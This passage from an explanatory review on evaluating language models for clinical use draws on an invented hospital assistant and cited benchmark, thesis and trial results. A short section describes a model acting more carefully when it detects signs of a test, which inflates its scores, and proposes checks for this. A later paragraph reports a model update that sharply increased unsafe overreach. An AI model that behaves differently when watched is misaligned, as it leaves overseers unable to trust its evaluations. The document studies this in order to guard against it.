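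Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and the hospital has already followed several, such as defining the property and keeping some cases private. They also recommend reading the failures to check whether they come from the property being tested. Suppose 12 of the assistant's 20 errors are the answer "observe overnight", which the scoring software can't classify. The test then partly measures whether the assistant follows the answer format.

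The review has limits. Reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52) on the 46 papers that two people coded, and the review didn't cover tests published only by companies or in medical journals. It also counted good practices instead of checking whether a benchmark's scores predict anything, which is harder, so it could credit a paper for a long justification that was wrong.

### Agreement and separation across 56 benchmarks

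In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. Benchmarks that measure the same concept should produce similar rankings, and more similar ones than benchmarks that measure different concepts. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the results depended on output format.

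Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlation between two benchmarks of the same concept was frequently close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks failed the second check, because a reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias test for recent commercial releases.

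Desai and colleagues found that shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor of similar rankings as shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a judge model, shared concept no longer predicted similarity. If the hospital uses one judge model to grade both source faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness, the two scores may agree because of the judge.

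Low agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours that each deserve their own test. High agreement is also ambiguous. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two tests can agree just because scores on both improve with model size.

### A method for separating capability from size

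Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to deal with that problem. The method treats a score *s* as the product of a few hidden capabilities *c*, each with a weight *l* for the task, plus measurement error:

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *l*₁*c*₁ + *l*₂*c*₂ + … + error

Each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size. Kearns fitted this to the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard method that ignores size and uses the raw scores found one dominant capability, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common and appeared to mostly reflect size. The new method, which accounts for size, found three substantial capabilities, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%.

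Kearns credits the inclusion of size for removing the dominant capability. But the thesis also reports a version with the logarithmic scale and without size, in which the three capabilities explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant capability therefore seems to have disappeared mostly because of the change of scale.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predicted scores on a task left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an earlier method based on scaling laws. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

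The method is promising for people who maintain large leaderboards, but it needs results from a great many models, so a hospital choosing between two systems can't use it. Kearns also tested it only on artificial reasoning puzzles.

### Whether constructed changes predict natural ones

Many of the hospital's tests use edited records. A system that performs well on these may still do poorly in a real new clinic, and it is hard to find a study of a range of language models that checks whether robustness to edits predicts performance in a new clinic.

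The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes natural noise, such as spelling mistakes people really make, from synthetic noise, such as swapped letters and shuffled words. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six such changes in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models and notes that two changes can affect the output to a similar degree while disrupting different parts of the model. Random corruption was also the weaker test in the study by Otmakhova and colleagues, so a model could pass it and still fail on the writing style of a particular group of doctors.

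The hospital can measure the relation for itself. The first version of the invented assistant lost about 37 points of accuracy at the clinic. Suppose it loses only 6 points when software rewrites the hospital's notes in shorthand. The edits then reproduce about a sixth of the loss seen at the clinic. To find out why, a doctor could write out 100 of the clinic's notes in full sentences without adding any facts. If accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, the clinic's real shorthand is the main problem and the software imitates it badly. If accuracy stays near 60%, the loss comes from differences in the patients or from facts missing in the notes, and no rewording test would have predicted it.

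Until someone shows otherwise, failing on edited records is a good reason to reject a system, and passing is a reason to test it on real records next.

### Test scores and results when people use the model

A model's score on a test can fail to predict its score on a more realistic version of that test. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration write that OpenAI models exceed 95% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They cite a study in which MedQA scores didn't predict performance on a version where the model had to collect the facts through conversation.

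Adding a human user changes the results again. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b on 396 exam questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgement, then had 650 people answer the questions, most of them while chatting with one of the models. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried to answer on their own. For single questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the user's was only about 0.45. Sampling error alone would have lowered it only to around 0.9. People left out parts of the question, which hurt GPT-4o's results, but they also caught some mistakes, which helped Llama's.

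These models are old, and trials with medical users point in different directions:

- In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points above the second group.
- *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, who found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without.
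- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, the benefit depended on how the model presented its advice. Neither its standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses improved physicians' accuracy significantly.

Help may be most useful to people who know least about the subject, but three trials with different tasks can't establish that.

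The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, where GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so relying on the judge model alone would have made the tool look better. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

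*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, with 9,691 patients. Notes and treatment plans were again better with the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

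The trial also shows that clinicians often didn't fully follow sound warnings. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 serious warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of them fully, 57.3% in part and 23.2% not at all, and the experts considered most of these decisions unjustified.

The invented hospital would face the same difficulty with sample size. To detect a fall in wrongful discharges from 3% to 2%, it needs about 3,800 patients who require admission in each group, and more if it assigns whole teams of doctors to one group or the other. It could start with a silent run, in which the assistant reads every new record and nobody sees its advice. This puts no patient at risk and shows whether the test score holds for live records, but it can't show what doctors would do with the advice.

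### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more carefully when something in the prompt suggests a test, and its score would then overstate how well it performs in real use. Invented names, unusually tidy notes or a question that no doctor would ask can reveal that a record is part of a test.

To check for this, the hospital can run the same 300 records twice, once as a test file and once through the ordinary record system with realistic names and times. If the assistant does worse in the second run by more than the normal variation between repeated runs, the test file overstates its performance. Equal results are weaker evidence, since the assistant may have recognised both runs as tests, or neither. It is also worth searching the assistant's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, though it may have responded to signs of a test without mentioning them.

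### Why conditions have to be combined

Suppose the developer has improved the invented assistant so that it can read the clinic's shorthand. The hospital tests the new version on 300 records from each site, with the decisive oxygen reading either at the end of the record or in the middle:

| Accuracy (invented) | Reading at the end | Reading in the middle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hospital records (familiar data) | 96% | 94% |
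| Clinic records (shifted data) | 93% | 78% |

Moving the reading costs 2 points on familiar data, and switching to clinic records costs 3 points when the reading is at the end. Adding the two losses predicts 96 − 2 − 3 = 91% for clinic records with the reading in the middle. Multiplying the relative losses also gives 91%. The real figure is 13 points lower, and this extra loss is called an interaction:

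interaction = 78 − 94 − 93 + 96 = −13 points.

With 300 records in each condition, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the result. Each difficulty probably removes what the assistant used to get around the other. It can find a full sentence about low oxygen in the middle of a long record, and it can interpret "sats 89 RA" just before the question, but it overlooks three abbreviations on page 140.

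Testing position only on the hospital's records, and the clinic's notes only with the decisive reading at the end, would have missed this interaction. The overall score would hardly have revealed it either. If 5% of patients come from the clinic and a quarter of all records have the decisive reading in the middle, overall accuracy is 95.2%, less than 0.2 points below what it would be without the interaction.

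The number of combinations grows quickly, with five yes-or-no conditions giving 32. Smaller interactions also take far more cases to find. To detect one of 3 points, the hospital would need about 2,300 records in each condition if it didn't reuse the same patients. It should start with conditions that occur together in practice, such as the clinic's wording and its layout. For a wider search, six well-chosen combinations of five conditions are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once. If the model does badly on one of these combinations, the hospital would need a follow-up test to find out which pair is responsible.

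### From results to a decision

The hospital should write its decision rules before it sees the results, as it did with its limits:

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Use | Every result lies wholly within its limit, including results for conditions that occur together |
| Restricted use | The failures affect only patients or functions that staff can identify and exclude beforehand |
| More testing | A result's interval includes the limit |
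| No use | A serious failure affects the main task, and nobody can tell beforehand which patients it will affect |

The invented results for the new version are:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Wrongful discharges, hospital records, worst position | 2 of 180 (1.1%) | 0.3–4.0% | At most 5% | Pass |
| Wrongful discharges, clinic records, reading at the end | 3 of 180 (1.7%) | 0.6–4.8% | At most 5% | Pass |
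| Wrongful discharges, clinic records, reading in the middle | 48 of 180 (26.7%) | 20.7–33.6% | At most 5% | Fail |
| Discharge plans with a penicillin, worst position | 0 of 400 | 0–0.95% | At most 1% | Pass |
| Summaries with an unsupported statement | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 0.3–2.9% | At most 2% | Undecided |
| Explanations that cite the 17 visits | 33 of 60 (55%) | 42–67% | At least 90% | Fail |

No single decision fits the whole assistant, so the hospital makes one for each function and group of patients.

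**The hospital should not use the assistant for clinic patients.** The assistant does well when the oxygen reading is at the end, but nobody knows where the decisive fact is until someone has read the record, so the hospital can't send it only the safe records. The hospital can exclude all clinic patients, because it knows where they came from. The developer could try the remedy proposed for allergies, using software to copy the latest vital signs to just before the question. The hospital would then repeat the combined test.

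**Use for hospital patients should be restricted.** Doctors may see the recommendation, with the findings under the heading "Relevant findings in the record". The findings shouldn't be called reasons, because the assistant failed the test that would justify doing so. The first months should be a trial, because the results so far don't show whether doctors make better decisions with the advice.

**Discharge summaries need more testing.** If the failure rate stays at 1%, about 800 summaries in total would be enough to bring the interval under the limit. Until then, doctors write the summaries themselves.

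A restriction on use works only if people follow it. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a trial in Boston in which 98 patients talked to a chatbot before an appointment while doctors followed the conversations in real time. The trial tested a supervised chatbot, so a clinic that dropped the supervision to save money could no longer rely on the results.

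The decision also applies to only one version of the assistant. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a test of cancer treatment decisions in which unsafe overreach rose from 56 to 158 cases between two versions of a model, while decisions to stop and ask for more evidence fell from 155 to 4. After an update, every function therefore returns to "more testing", however good the supplier's own benchmark results are.

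A single combined score would have hidden most of this. The average of the six success rates in the table is 87%. An assistant that scored 87% on each measure would have the same average, but it would include a penicillin in 13% of allergic patients' discharge plans. Averaging lets a good result on one measure offset a dangerous one on another, even though an accurate discharge summary doesn't help a patient whose low oxygen went undetected.

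The same can happen when a developer improves the wrong property. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, made a model's answers more reproducible by making its word choice less random, but the model still underrated urgent cases. A score that averaged consistency and safety would have gone up despite these errors.
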